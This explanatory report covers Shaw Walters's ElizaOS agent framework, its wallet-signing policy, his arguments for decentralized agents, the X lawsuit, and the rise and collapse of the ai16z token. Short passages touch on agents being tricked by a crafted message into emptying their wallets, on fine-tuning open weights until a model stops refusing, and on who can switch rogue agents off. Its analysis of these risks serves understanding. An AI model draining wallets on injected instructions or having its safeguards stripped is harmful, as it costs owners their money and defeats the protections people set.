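# Shaw Walters's case for open, decentralized AI agents and agent economies

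## Who Shaw Walters is and what ElizaOS does

Shaw Walters is a programmer who created ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building AI agents. He also created ai16z, a crypto fund that he and his collaborators presented as run by an AI investor. In this report, an AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as posting a message, calling other software or sending money. An agent framework is the code that connects the model to memory, tools and accounts.

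Walters argues that agents should be open, meaning that anyone can read, run and change them and that many people own them. He also argues that agents should hold wallets and trade, and that agents working together in swarms, giving one another tasks, will form an economy. These claims are independent. A person could want open agents but not want them to handle money, and a company that keeps its models closed could run a very large swarm.

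A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single bank or firm controls it. A wallet is the set of cryptographic keys that lets a person or program hold and send assets on that ledger. A token is a tradable crypto asset, in Walters's case one sold as a stake or a vote in a project. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that automatically enforces rules, such as a spending cap. ai16z was a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, which is a group that pools money and makes decisions through token votes and code.

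### From game worlds to agents

Walters came to agents through video games. In early 2026 he told the trade site BlockchainGamer.biz, in *Eliza Labs’ Shaw on AI agents, building AI RuneScape and P(doom)*, that he had been programming for 15 years. He said he was drawn early on to an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that players should be able to take a character out of one game and keep it. He joined Webaverse, a project that sold land in a 3D world as NFTs (tokens that each stand for one particular digital item). Hackers stole its treasury and the project died. He kept trying to build a browser game that felt alive, which led him to AI characters.

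IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia that draws on his podcast interviews, gives more of his background. Walters belonged to a small community that tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, before ChatGPT, and by late 2021 he was earning a living from AI-driven virtual characters. After Webaverse, where he was a lead developer, he co-founded Magic, a tool for building agents without writing code. Its users wanted help making agents more than they wanted a tool. Walters wrote Eliza as an example inside Magic but found the no-code approach too limiting. He had come to see agents as web software, so he rebuilt the system in TypeScript, a programming language common in web development.

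Two of his earlier experiences bear on his later views. On the Delphi Podcast, he said that he had lost control of an earlier open-source project, which then sold for $75 million, and that he received none of the money. An early agent of his on Twitter also drew little attention. He thought this was because it had no connection to crypto and its speculative markets. So part of the original reason for linking agents to tokens was publicity. That reason is easy to confuse with the economic argument for giving agents wallets, but it doesn't make the economic argument wrong.

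### One message through an ElizaOS agent

*Eliza* (Walters, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework's design, and the project's current documentation describes the same main parts. To see how these parts work, suppose someone on Discord, a chat service, asks an agent to send five tokens to an address.

A connector for Discord passes the message to the runtime, the central program that runs the agent. The runtime checks the message and stores it in a database. The agent can also have connectors for Telegram or X. Because they all feed one runtime, the agent keeps the same personality and memory across platforms.

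Next the runtime gathers context. Small pieces of code called providers each fetch one kind of information, such as the time, recent messages, stored facts about the user, the balance of a wallet, or the list of actions the agent can take. The runtime finds older material with vector search, which turns texts into lists of numbers and retrieves the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the new message. One provider supplies the character file, a configuration file in which the developer sets the agent's name, backstory, traits, style of speech and language model. The runtime combines all of this into a single state and gives it to the model, which has no other source of information about the agent's identity and history.

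The model then chooses an action. ElizaOS's *Components* guide defines an action as a named task with a description, a list of alternative names, examples of when to use it, a validation check and a handler. The alternative names help the agent match unexpectedly phrased requests, so "swap" and "trade" can trigger the same action. ElizaOS includes thirteen standard actions, such as replying, ignoring a message, joining a channel and generating an image. Plugins, packages that developers can write and share independently, add the others. By early 2026, Walters counted more than 250 plugins.

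Sending tokens is one of the guide's examples. The validation check looks for the word "send" and for the characters that begin an Ethereum address. If it finds both, the handler reads the address and amount from the message, makes the transfer and reports success or failure. The model picks the action, and ordinary code moves the money. The sample check doesn't verify who sent the message or whether that person has any right to the tokens. It is a teaching example, and Walters and colleagues warn that actions with financial consequences need robust validation and error handling. The framework leaves much of that work to whoever writes the plugin.

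Finally, evaluators review the exchange, extract facts worth keeping, track whether the agent has met its goals and write the results to memory, where providers can find them next time. ElizaOS's *Core Runtime* guide lists seven steps in the full sequence: receipt, storage, state composition, action selection, action execution, evaluation and response. A longer task repeats part of the cycle, and each action can use the result of the previous one.

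The guide also shows how a swarm works in code. A developer can send separate messages to a research agent and a writing agent at the same time, and one agent can forward a message to another through the same function that handles messages from people. This mechanism lets agents pass work to each other, but it doesn't create an economy by itself. Walters's larger claim depends on what agents do with it.

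### Whose intelligence it is

None of these parts is a language model. The framework works with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and with Meta's Llama, according to a 2026 README, the introductory page of ElizaOS's code repository. Llama has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models as a service and don't release the weights. An agent that relies on one of those models can therefore stop working if the company cuts off its account, even if all of its ElizaOS code is open.

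Walters gives the models most of the credit. He told BlockchainGamer.biz that "it was never a framework problem" and that he could plug new models into things he had built three years before and get something close to general intelligence.

The one general test in the 2025 paper fits that judgement. It used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that people find simple but that require browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning. Walters and colleagues ran three identical Eliza agents that voted on each answer, and scored 19.4% on average, compared with 29% for GPT-4o with plugins and 49.3% for Langfun, another framework. They called their result moderate. The comparison mixes different models and methods, so it can't isolate what the framework contributed, but it gives no sign that Eliza made its models more capable than rival set-ups did. Eliza instead offered connections, above all to blockchains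 and social media.

### Where the wallet sits

A wallet key is a secret string that lets anyone who has it spend the wallet's money. A language model is a poor place to keep one because a user might get the model to repeat it. ElizaOS's *Wallet & Crypto* guide describes a way to keep keys away from agent code that runs in a sandbox, a restricted compartment. The keys stay with the host, the main program outside the sandbox. The agent drafts an unsigned transaction and submits it to a signing service, which checks it against a policy. If the draft passes, the service signs it and returns only the signed transaction to the agent.

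The service checks each request against the policy in a fixed order and rejects it at the first failure. It first checks whether it has already processed the request, then which blockchain and contract the transaction addresses, how much it would send, which function it would call, and how many requests have arrived in the last hour and day. By default, it rejects transactions over 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) and allows ten transactions an hour and fifty a day. Transactions above 0.01 ether need human approval and expire if they don't get it within five minutes. Under these settings, an agent that goes wrong can lose at most 0.5 ether a day without human approval.

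The cap limits only the ether attached to a transaction. A transfer of another token, such as a dollar stablecoin, normally attaches no ether and carries its amount in the transaction's data, so the cap doesn't limit it. To restrict these transfers, an operator has to fill in the lists of permitted contracts and functions. Both lists start empty, which means everything is allowed.

The separation is also limited because code that runs in the host process, outside the sandbox, can read the keys in the host's working environment. The host also keeps the keys in an unencrypted configuration file that only the computer's owner may open. A newer wallet package addresses part of this problem. According to its description in Pkg Stats' *@elizaos/plugin-wallet*, it takes keys on a desktop computer from the operating system's keychain and can optionally place the money in an account that a smart contract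 controls. The spending limit is then stored on the blockchain, where a compromised host can't simply edit it. In the cloud and on phones, a separate service called Steward handles custody. The package replaces nine older ones, including those for Ethereum-type chains and Solana, and its developers describe it as still under construction.

### What has changed since the paper

In January 2025, ElizaOS's first design principle was to prioritize developers working in "Web3", the industry's name for applications built on blockchains. Walters and colleagues measured adoption by the combined market value of projects using ElizaOS, which was above $20 billion on 1 January 2025. That figure reflects the prices of partners' tokens near the top of a boom, and it doesn't measure how many people used the agents. Interest among programmers is easier to count. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software,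 recorded 18,283 stars (bookmarks by users) and 5,509 copies of the repository by May 2026, up from about 3,300 and 880 in December 2024.

By August 2026, ElizaOS had shifted its emphasis and was calling itself an "agentic operating system". Its README describes an app for web, desktop and phone that handles calendars, reminders, documents and the inbox. Wallets, "with approval boundaries", are one item in a long list. Some versions run a whole Linux or Android device. The developers have archived all code from the first two generations of the framework.

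Eliza-1, a set of models that run on the user's own machine, is the most important addition for Walters's argument about openness. The models come in four sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and build on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Once they are downloaded, some tasks need no internet connection. This answers part of the objection about closed labs, but the project still builds on weights that a very large company chose to release. Local models have also been awkward in practice. In April 2026, a developer reported that models running through Ollama, a program for running models locally, kept returning replies in a format the framework could not read.

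The paper lists its TypeScript-only support as a limitation and includes adding Python and Rust as a goal. In early 2026 Walters said that both versions were coming, but the August README still describes a TypeScript framework.

### Timeline

Walters's team opened the Eliza repository on 9 July 2024. In October 2024 the investment fund ai16z launched on the Solana blockchain, with a plan for an AI agent to make its investment decisions. On 11 December 2024 the crypto podcast Bankless released *One Billion AI Agents* (2024), an 80-minute interview that ends with Walters discussing swarms and what he calls the "World Mind". The project changed its name to ElizaOS in January 2025 after the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, objected to the old one. In February 2026 his company, Eliza Labs, reorganized into small teams with fixed budgets and launched products that charge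 fees, according to ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026). These included Babylon, where agents argue and bet on predictions, and betting on duels in Hyperscape, an online role-playing game. On 12 April 2026 Walters announced that Eliza Labs was closing, which ElizaOS (2026) attributed to a worsening market, a treasury that was running out and missed revenue targets. Later that month, ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026) noted that a separate foundation remained responsible for the token. Walters declared the token dead in a post that Castro's *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (2026) dates to 4 August 2026. He had already settled a lawsuit by token holders and was raising capital for the open-source software. In The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), he says that he owns the intellectual property, is starting over,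 and will never let a token near Eliza again. He describes his work as open-source agents, "going where the big corps won't go".

### The record of his views

Walters has not written a systematic account of his views. The Eliza paper comes closest, but it has fourteen authors and is mostly about software. Little more than a sentence of it argues for decentralized AI, on the grounds that connecting agents to blockchains could spread the benefits of technology more fairly. The rest of his arguments are in podcasts, posts on X and notes from the project's community.

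The notes need careful reading because some are machine-made summaries of chat, and they can seem to conflict. ElizaOS keeps them in a repository of news and discussion summaries meant partly as reference material for AI systems. In mid-April 2026, the community update recorded that the project had retired its planning goals for version 3, while ElizaOS's *Weekly Newsletter* (2026) for the same week reported that Walters was building full-time and that version 3 was close to a beta release. The project may have retired only an old plan, but the summaries don't make that clear.

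The tone of his posts is another difficulty. "I see myself as a comedian and a performance artist," he told BlockchainGamer.biz, and he defended provocation as a way to get investors to notice a product. He says that ai16z started as a joke about a16z, but that he was serious in asking why not everyone can invest in startups.

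## Why he wants agents open and in many hands

Walters set out his argument for many separate agents in a podcast interview in late 2024, which the Chinese crypto outlet BlockBeats published in edited translation. The host had brought up the Shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction whose name AI developers use, half joking, for whatever alien thing might sit behind a chatbot's friendly manner. Walters took it to stand for the fear of one entity, stronger than everybody else, in control of everything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

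1. The danger is a single all-powerful AI under a single controller.
2. Thousands of agents can run on separate local machines, isolated from one another, and no single party can take over all of them.
3. So a diverse, decentralized ecosystem of agents is the protection against that danger.

He supported this with a comparison to evolution, in which life branches in many directions, most lines die out and the survivors are tough. He also compared AI with crypto, which started small and improved under constant attack. If the whole world had been running on crypto and someone had stolen three trillion dollars, he argued, the economy would have collapsed. That is a good reason to expose agents to attack while they are still weak, but a closed lab could do that too.

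The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because they concern capture, and an agent that nobody has captured may still be helpless against a much stronger AI. Walters didn't explain what the thousands of agents would do if a Shoggoth appeared. They might resist it together, or their existence might keep any one system from gaining such a lead. Both possibilities depend heavily on how capable the local agents are.

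His other reasons are practical. In ElizaOS's *Shaw + Polygon Labs Interview* (2025), a summary of a conversation with staff of a blockchain company, he argues that sharing code speeds up development and adoption, and he recommends running models locally first and adding cloud services as needed. ai16z's *Memes, AI Agents, and DAOs* (2024), a set of notes on a group discussion he took part in, includes remarks that "code is cheap", that proprietary software no longer makes sense, and that Microsoft and Facebook are the competition. The notes don't identify the speakers, but the remarks fit what Walters told the late-2024 interviewer, which was that anyone was welcome to copy his project's trading agent and build ahead of the team, and that he would promote their work.

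By 2026 Walters was putting more emphasis on the falling cost of code. GreenPill (2026), a podcast on crypto and public goods, summarizes his view as software getting cheaper while ownership and coordination matter more. He told BlockchainGamer.biz that he expected to spend $80,000 on the kind of game that had cost its original makers $6 million. If he is right, publishing a framework sacrifices little but also doesn't help its recipients much, because an AI could have written them something similar. The model, the machines that run it and access to an audience stay expensive, and large companies hold most of those. The aim Walters gave in August 2026, that people should own their data and not "pay to be smart", concerns these expensive parts much more than the framework.

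### Catastrophe and the date of AGI

In late 2024 Walters said that ruin was the default outcome unless people acted. He mainly worried that governments would handle mass unemployment as badly as he thought they had handled the pandemic, and that the richest five percent would take the gains while others went hungry. He said he wasn't afraid of AI destroying humanity, and that people could just switch off agents that suddenly tried to kill them.

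Just over a year later, BlockchainGamer.biz asked for his P(doom), the probability that a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Walters objected to reducing a complicated future to one number. "I just don't believe in doom," he said, and he expected the best and worst outcomes to happen together. He then said his P(doom) had at least ten dimensions and was low on some of them, "but mostly it's pretty high". He didn't name the dimensions, so nobody can check the estimate against events.

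His view changed less than these remarks suggest. In both interviews he treated the outcome as uncertain and dwelt on lost jobs. But he was less confident in 2026. He said he could no longer picture the world a few years ahead, as he once could, and he didn't repeat the reassurance about switching agents off.

Delphi Digital's *AI Agents*, a recap of a podcast with several agent developers, reports that Walters also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 18 months. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, but the recap gives the forecast in one line and doesn't define the term. Counting from late 2024, the 18 months ended around mid-2026. In January 2025, Walters and colleagues were vaguer, projecting models that could carry out long, complex plans "within the forthcoming years".

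In early 2026, months before his forecast's deadline, he said that new models plugged into his old software were "near AGI", and later in the same conversation that "we also have AGI". By his own account, the forecast roughly came true. But he also said that agents were "really bad" at trading and governance because the models had almost no training data for either. An AI with gaps like that isn't general in the usual sense. Without a definition of AGI, we can't conclude much from the forecast. Still, he was right that progress would be fast. He reported programming 50 times faster than before, and he thought his own skill might stop mattering within a year.

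### Three kinds of openness

An agent's framework code, model weights and hosting can each be open. Hosting is open if users choose and control the machine that does the computing and can move to another.

ElizaOS's framework code is always open, and Walters and colleagues stress that every part of it is an ordinary program under the user's full control. Whether the model weights and hosting are open depends on the developer's choices, and the project's own examples often use closed services. The paper's shortest sample program selects Anthropic as the model provider. The documentation's *Twitter Agent* example loads a plugin for OpenAI's models and connects to X with keys that X issues.

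A developer who follows that example gets open code between two closed services. The user can rewrite the agent's personality, memory and actions, but can't inspect the model or keep an old version after the lab withdraws it. Each request goes to the lab's computers, usually for a fee. Such an agent meets neither part of Walters's August 2026 aim, because the user's data goes to the lab and the user pays to be smart.

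| Set-up | Framework code | Model weights | Where the model runs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaOS with a closed lab's model | Open | Closed | The lab's machines | The user or the lab |
| ElizaOS with an open-weight model on a rented server | Open | Open | A cloud company's machines | The user or the cloud company |
| ElizaOS with Eliza-1 on a home computer | Open | Open | The user's machine | The user |

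The case for running agents at home doesn't depend on crypto. At a 2025 conference, Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the machine-learning software PyTorch, argued that people can tolerate one company's restrictions in a map or an email service because the tool does a single job, but that an agent that takes many kinds of everyday action is a much broader commitment (AI Engineer, 2025). Walters wants something similar, and in early 2026 he was working on computing that no provider could lock developers out of. He was also using Claude, Anthropic's closed model, which he said wrote some infrastructure code better than he did.

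### The dispute with X

An agent that posts on X also depends on X, whichever set-up in the table it uses. Walters chose that dependence. In late 2024 he opposed building a separate network for agents to talk on, and he hoped that Elon Musk, X's owner, would come to see the platform as the place where agents and people meet. In June 2025 X suspended Walters's account and his company's.

CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization* gives Walters's side. X invited Eliza Labs to collaborate. After meetings at X's headquarters in February 2025, X demanded that the company buy a licence for $600,000 a year, although Eliza Labs was already paying more than $20,000 a year in fees. Eliza Labs declined, and X suspended the accounts. X then allegedly asked for detailed technical documents as a condition of restoring them, and used what it learned to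 build 3D avatars, voice and telephone features for the products of xAI, Musk's AI company.

Eliza Labs and Walters sued X in a federal court in California on 27 August 2025. Their main claim fell under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law against monopolization, so they had to show that X had monopoly power in a market. They defined that market as "short form public posting" and argued that the rival services Bluesky and Threads were too small to compete in it (Agraz, 2025, *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations*). They also alleged misrepresentation and unfair business practices. They argued that Section 230, the law that generally shields platforms from suits over content moderation, didn't protect X because X had suspended them to eliminate a competitor. In the complaint, quoted by MLex (2025), they called the licence fee a "pretextual barrier" against nonprofits,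 small developers and open-source rivals. They wanted their accounts back, an end to any blocking of links to their code, the profits X had made from the alleged copying, and triple damages.

X responded in October by asking to transfer the case to Texas because its terms of service require users to sue there, according to MLex's *X seeks transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). The California judge agreed within days, finding that Eliza Labs had not shown the "grave inconvenience" that would override the clause, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025).

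No court decided whether the allegations were true. In December the two sides agreed to drop all claims, and the Texas court dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice at Eliza Labs' request, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025). Eliza Labs therefore can't bring those claims again. By 31 December X had restored both accounts after a six-month ban, as MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025) reports, though neither side had announced a settlement. "We almost died," Walters wrote on his return. In early 2026 he was inviting developers to message him on X again.

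However, ElizaOS (2025) announced in an August weekly update that X had backed down and restored the accounts. Walters's own post on his return in December makes that hard to believe, unless X later suspended them again.

The evidence that X was trying to crush a rival is weak. The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s* describes a sweep that also hit launchpads and trading tools for joke tokens, and X gave no reason at the time. X may also have objected to the project's library for posting to the platform, which, according to Ecosyste.ms' *agent-twitter-client*, works without X's official programming interface and can log in with a username and password. X could reasonably see that as a way around paid access, although nothing ties the library to the suspension.

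The episode is much better evidence of the project's dependence on one company. X cut it off from its main audience for half a year, and X's terms of service determined which court would hear the complaint. X couldn't stop the software, however. During the ban, the team finished a version of the framework and moved holders from the old token to a new one. Open weights and a home computer would not have solved the problem, because an agent still needs an account to reach people on X. An audience is much harder to copy than a program, but Walters tried anyway. His prediction game, Babylon, began as a home-made version of X full of AI agents.

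### Whether to release the weights

Walters's argument depends on good open weights. If agents rent a closed lab's model, that lab can interfere with all of them, however many machines they run on. So a strong case against releasing powerful weights is also a case against his plan.

That case rests on two facts in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A developer can't recall weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a hosted model. A model refuses dangerous requests largely because its developer trained it to, and anyone who has the weights can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, fix a flaw for every user at once and close an account, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer.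 If the developer has misjudged how dangerous the model is, it can't undo the release, and a single malicious user may be enough to cause the harm.

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture firm whose name ai16z parodied, argues in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* that open source is critical for security, innovation and competition. He has a financial interest in the question, but his argument is serious. If a few labs hold all the strongest models, those labs, or a government that pressures them, can decide who gets to use AI, and outsiders can't examine the models for flaws. Restrictions also bind only the developers who obey them, and weights already downloaded stay in circulation.

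Neither side's argument holds for every model. Horowitz's is stronger for models whose misuse would only be a nuisance, because releasing them permanently does little harm. But if a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, more competition does little to make up for that risk. Walters treats all agents alike, so his argument gives no way to decide which models should be released. He can publish framework code either way, but running thousands of capable agents locally requires the models' weights.

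### Who switches them off

Walters's reassurance that people could switch off agents that turned on them is hard to reconcile with his protection against the Shoggoth. In the same interview he also said, according to the translation, that the separate agents would be uncontrollable, which would mean that no one could switch them all off.

His partial answer is that owners can stop their own agents and platforms can ban agents that misbehave, which is why he wants agents to work on public social media, where people can see them. Owners can stop agents that cause harm by accident, but this doesn't help when the owner wants the harm. A platform ban stops spam and manipulation on that platform, but the program keeps running and may still be able to send money or attack other computers. The platform Walters had in mind was X, which banned him within a year.

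A weaker version of the argument holds up. If many owners control the off switches for their own agents, one party would struggle to seize all the agents, but nobody could quickly stop them all either. That is a good tradeoff if a rogue agent does limited damage before others can respond, and a terrible one if it can do something irreversible. Walters assumed the damage would be limited when he said that people could just switch a bad agent off.

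### Whether a thousand copies are independent

Running agents on separate machines doesn't make them independent if they all use the same model. Suppose 1,000 people each run an agent at home, and someone writes a message to trick agents into emptying their wallets. Suppose also that any given model has a 1% chance of falling for it. If every agent ran a different model with unrelated flaws, the trick would work on about ten agents. If they all ran the same model in the same way, it would have a 99% chance of working on none of them and a 1% chance of working on all 1,000. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases, but using different models almost eliminates the chance of losing every agent at once, which is the kind of disaster Walters wants to prevent.

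Real agents fall between these extremes. ElizaOS agents differ in their instructions, memories and plugins, so a trick that works on one may fail on another with the same model. Different models can also share flaws, since their developers train them on much of the same text. All the Eliza-1 models build on Gemma 4, so a weakness in Gemma could appear in all of them.

The vote among three identical agents in the Eliza paper has the same weakness. It can correct a random error by one agent, but not an error that all three share. The paper gives no score for a single Eliza agent, so readers can't tell how much the voting helped.

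His argument therefore depends on having many models from different developers, as well as many machines. ElizaOS makes it easy to swap models, but few organizations can afford to train a strong one, so many owners choosing freely could still end up with the same two or three models.

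## Agents that earn and invest, and who would own them

Walters wants many people to own agents partly because he expects agents to make money. In the late-2024 interview that BlockBeats translated, he argued that agents had been slow to spread on social media because nobody could profit from them. An agent with a wallet can earn money by selling a service, buy what it needs and invest the rest. His examples were a counselling agent and a financial one. People pay for what they find useful or entertaining, so good agents should earn more, and an agent that only promotes tokens should put off its audience.

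Walters expected driverless trucks to put people who drive for a living, by his count 5% of people, out of work within three or four years. Dockworkers were already fighting machines that he called ten times as efficient. One remedy is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Walters liked the idea but trusted neither governments nor big companies to do it well. "Nobody's coming to save us. We have to save ourselves," he said in the Polygon Labs conversation that ElizaOS summarizes.

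Walters proposed instead that communities own the agents that produce the income. A community could give newcomers some starting money, pay members each month for their work for the community, and run an AI investor whose returns everyone shares. A grandmother who would never trade well herself could join and benefit. When the host asked how far off the first AI billionaire was, Walters said he expected something more like a collective billionaire, a leading AI character owned by a community. He hoped people would use the freedom for family, spiritual life and research that earns nothing.

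Walters's argument is weakest where it moves from agents having wallets to communities owning the agents. A wallet lets an agent hold money but doesn't determine who owns the agent, and a large company can give its agents wallets as easily as a community can. People who lose their jobs would also need to own a stake in the agents before their wages stop. If those stakes are tokens sold on the open market, they go to people with money to spare.

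The amount of money is also a problem. If a community owned $1 billion of agents and investments that returned 5% a year, it would earn $50 million a year, enough to pay about 4,200 people $1,000 a month. A collective billionaire could therefore support a small town, but not all the drivers in Walters's example.

An agent's income doesn't always reflect its usefulness either, since it can also make money through fraud. In a podcast transcript on StationLM, Haseeb Qureshi, a crypto investor who thinks that blockchains suit software better than people, asks where agents have an advantage over humans and says "the answer is crime."

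### Whether an agent can invest well

The host asked Walters whether his plan would end with AIs trading against one another. Walters agreed that this wouldn't work if they were only speculating, because the market would become too efficient to leave any opportunities. If a thousand agents notice the same underpriced token, the first few to buy it push the price up until it is no longer a bargain. Traders in such a market gain mostly from one another's losses.

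So he wanted the AI investor to back new businesses, as venture capital firms do. He imagined someone proposing a system that lets anyone run moderation on Discord for $10 a month. The customers' fees would bring in money from outside, so investors could profit without other investors losing.

This is a good answer, but it makes the agent's task much harder. Choosing start-ups takes judgement about people and products, and the results can take years to appear. Walters's evidence that machines could do well came from trading instead. He pointed to Wall Street's bots, which beat human traders through better information and speed, and said that a simple rule for buying and selling could almost guarantee a profit in a rising market. But almost any rule that buys will make money then, so the profit would be little evidence of skill. ai16z would also have to compete with the Wall Street bots. Its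 advantage was supposed to be tips from its community, weighted by how much the AI trusted each person.

Qureshi also says that an agent told only to make money will try what thousands of similar agents have already tried, because it stays near the centre of its training data. If he is right, giving everybody an AI investor could leave them all with much the same investments.

Walters himself became more cautious. "These agents are managing real capital today," he said in September 2025, as quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025). In October he advised against giving an agent money and expecting a profit, and in early 2026 he blamed agents' poor trading on a lack of training data. These remarks are compatible, because an agent can manage capital badly, but a community that intends to live off an AI investor needs it to invest well.

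### ai16z as a trial

ai16z was his attempt to put the scheme into practice. It raised $75,000 in October 2024 on daos.fun, a platform for launching investment DAOs. Its AI investor was called Marc AIndreessen, after Marc Andreessen, one of a16z's founders. According to Decentralised.co's *Ep 28- From Mixing Music to Teaching Computers to Trade*, people who held enough tokens could talk to the agent, pitch ideas and try to influence its decisions.

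Walters described ai16z's purpose in several interviews. Unchained introduces its episode with his vision of a world where financial freedom drives human progress, and its listed topics include whether agents can be good at trading. The description of Bankless' *One Billion AI Agents Are Coming (ai16z Creator Interview)* also mentions agents that manage DAOs and connect blockchains to real-world uses, and one chapter covers AI-powered contributors and "fixing DAOs". So ai16z was meant to change how groups run themselves as well as make money for them.

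Nelson (2024) reported for the news site CoinDesk in November that ai16z billed itself as a venture fund "completely managed by an AI agent". Its token was then worth more than $300 million. In the late-2024 interview, the host put the token's value at $200 million to $400 million, but Walters said the AI investor hadn't started trading. It was in a group chat, collecting tips and learning whom to trust.

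Buyers were paying far more than the fund's assets were worth. In December 2024 the token traded at about $800 million while the DAO managed $21 million, according to Decentralised.co, or about $38 for each dollar in the fund. Buyers paid the other $37 because they had hopes for the AI investor, were enthusiastic about the Eliza framework, or expected to sell at a higher price.

The token's total value peaked at about $2.5 billion on 2 January 2025 and had fallen about 96%, to $104 million, by late September. Walters was still quoting the January figure of $20 billion for the combined value of projects using ElizaOS.

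The token's price is a poor measure of whether an AI can invest. It reflects what people would pay for the token, and it would have soared and crashed in much the same way whether the AI investor had picked well, badly or not at all. The price is better evidence about tokens as a form of community ownership, because a person who bought in at the peak, hoping for security, had lost nearly everything within nine months.

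### What the swap did to a holder's share

In November 2025 the project replaced the ai16z token with ELIZAOS. The total supply rose from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion, but holders received only six new tokens for each old one. Kraken's *Notice of AI16Z migration* (2025) confirms the ratio for that exchange's customers, based on what they held on 11 November.

A holder with 11 million old tokens, or 1% of the supply, would have received 66 million new tokens in the swap, which is 0.6% of 11 billion. A ten-for-one swap would have kept the share at 1%. The immediate dilution was mild, however, because not all the new tokens were on the market at first. ElizaOS (2025) gave the circulating supply as about 7.48 billion on 11 November, and the holder would have had 0.88% of that. The rest of the dilution would follow as the project released more tokens. Growth from 6.6 billion to 11 billion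 is an increase of two-thirds, although the same documentation describes it as 40%, which is the portion of the final supply that did not go to existing holders.

Accounts differ on who got four of every ten new tokens. Bankless' *Eliza's Ethereum Migration* reported that they went into a "Generative Treasury" run entirely by autonomous agents, and called this a forced "tithe". The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit alleged that insiders got them. The project's release schedule has separate entries for the team, the foundation, the wider community, trading liquidity and a locked allocation under a SAFT, a contract that sells future tokens to private investors. Those entries are hard to reconcile with a single treasury run by agents.

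Bankless also found that the documentation didn't explain what the new token was for. Walters said he planned to use revenue from Eliza Cloud, a hosted service, to buy and destroy tokens, so that each remaining token would represent a larger share of the total. Holders would have benefited indirectly from the business, but only if it earned revenue and the team chose to spend it this way.

Meanwhile the token's price kept falling. A chat summary from March 2026 recorded complaints that the project paid developers in its own token (ElizaOS, 2026). A developer owed $5,000 needs 5 million tokens at a tenth of a cent each, and 10 million once the price has halved. If developers sell the tokens to pay their bills, they have to sell more as the price falls, which lowers it again.

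### Two tokens and two final values

Reports from August 2026 seem to differ on the remaining market value. *ElizaOS Token Collapses After Treasury-Draining Lawsuit Settlement* (Le, 2026) puts it at $2.15 million, and The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* puts it at about $305,000.

The two figures probably value different tokens. The Defiant's is for the "ai16z token", while Le's is for ELIZAOS. CoinGecko's *AI16Z Price* still listed 1.1 billion old tokens after Walters's announcement, worth $225,743 in total, and CoinMarketCap's *ai16z price* also lists the old token separately from the new one. Dividing each value by the number of tokens supports this explanation. The Defiant's figure comes to about 0.028 cents per old token, and Le's comes to about 0.024 cents per new token if 8.86 billion were in circulation, as CoinMarketCap's *elizaOS price* reported in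 May. The prices per token were similar, so the totals differed mainly because there were eight times as many new tokens.

| Date | Token | Market value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ai16z | About $800 million | Decentralised.co |
| January 2025 (peak) | ai16z | About $2.5 billion | The Defiant |
| September 2025 | ai16z | $104 million | The Block |
| May 2026 | ELIZAOS | $8.75 million | CoinMarketCap |
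| August 2026 | ELIZAOS | $2.15 million | Le |
| August 2026 | ai16z | About $305,000 | The Defiant |

### The lawsuit and how it ended

In April 2026 the law firm Burwick Law filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York against Walters, Eliza Labs, the DAO and Sebastian Quinn-Watson. The plaintiff, Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, sought to represent everyone who had bought the token since its launch. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* lists six claims: deceptive practices and false advertising under New York law, two similar claims under California law, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment.

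The central allegation was that people ran a fund the defendants had sold as autonomous. The complaint cited a report by the news site Protos, published within a week of the launch, that humans were operating the AI agent. Walters himself said the agent hadn't begun trading. That doesn't prove people ran the fund, but it conflicts with the claim that an AI completely managed it.

The plaintiff also alleged that the defendants had used a16z's reputation without permission and diluted holders in the swap without disclosing it first. The second claim is open to challenge because The Block published the six-for-one ratio in September 2025, weeks before the swap. The plaintiff would have had to show that the defendants hid the size of the new supply or who was getting the rest of it. According to the complaint, 15% went to undisclosed private investors, 10% to the team and contributors, and the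 remainder to entities the defendants controlled.

The complaint also covered a second Eliza-themed token, which appeared in November 2024. It alleged that Walters had publicly ruled out a new coin while working on one, and that an earlier token called eliza lost about 87% of its value when the new one launched. Walters told Nelson at the time that the new token was "essential" and belonged to a partner, not to ai16z. The complaint alleged that a wallet linked to an ai16z partner known as "Logan" had sold just before the announcement. It identified at least 3,945 wallets that had lost money, and Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* reports that it listed insider sales of about $2.5 million, $2.5 million and $4.8 million.

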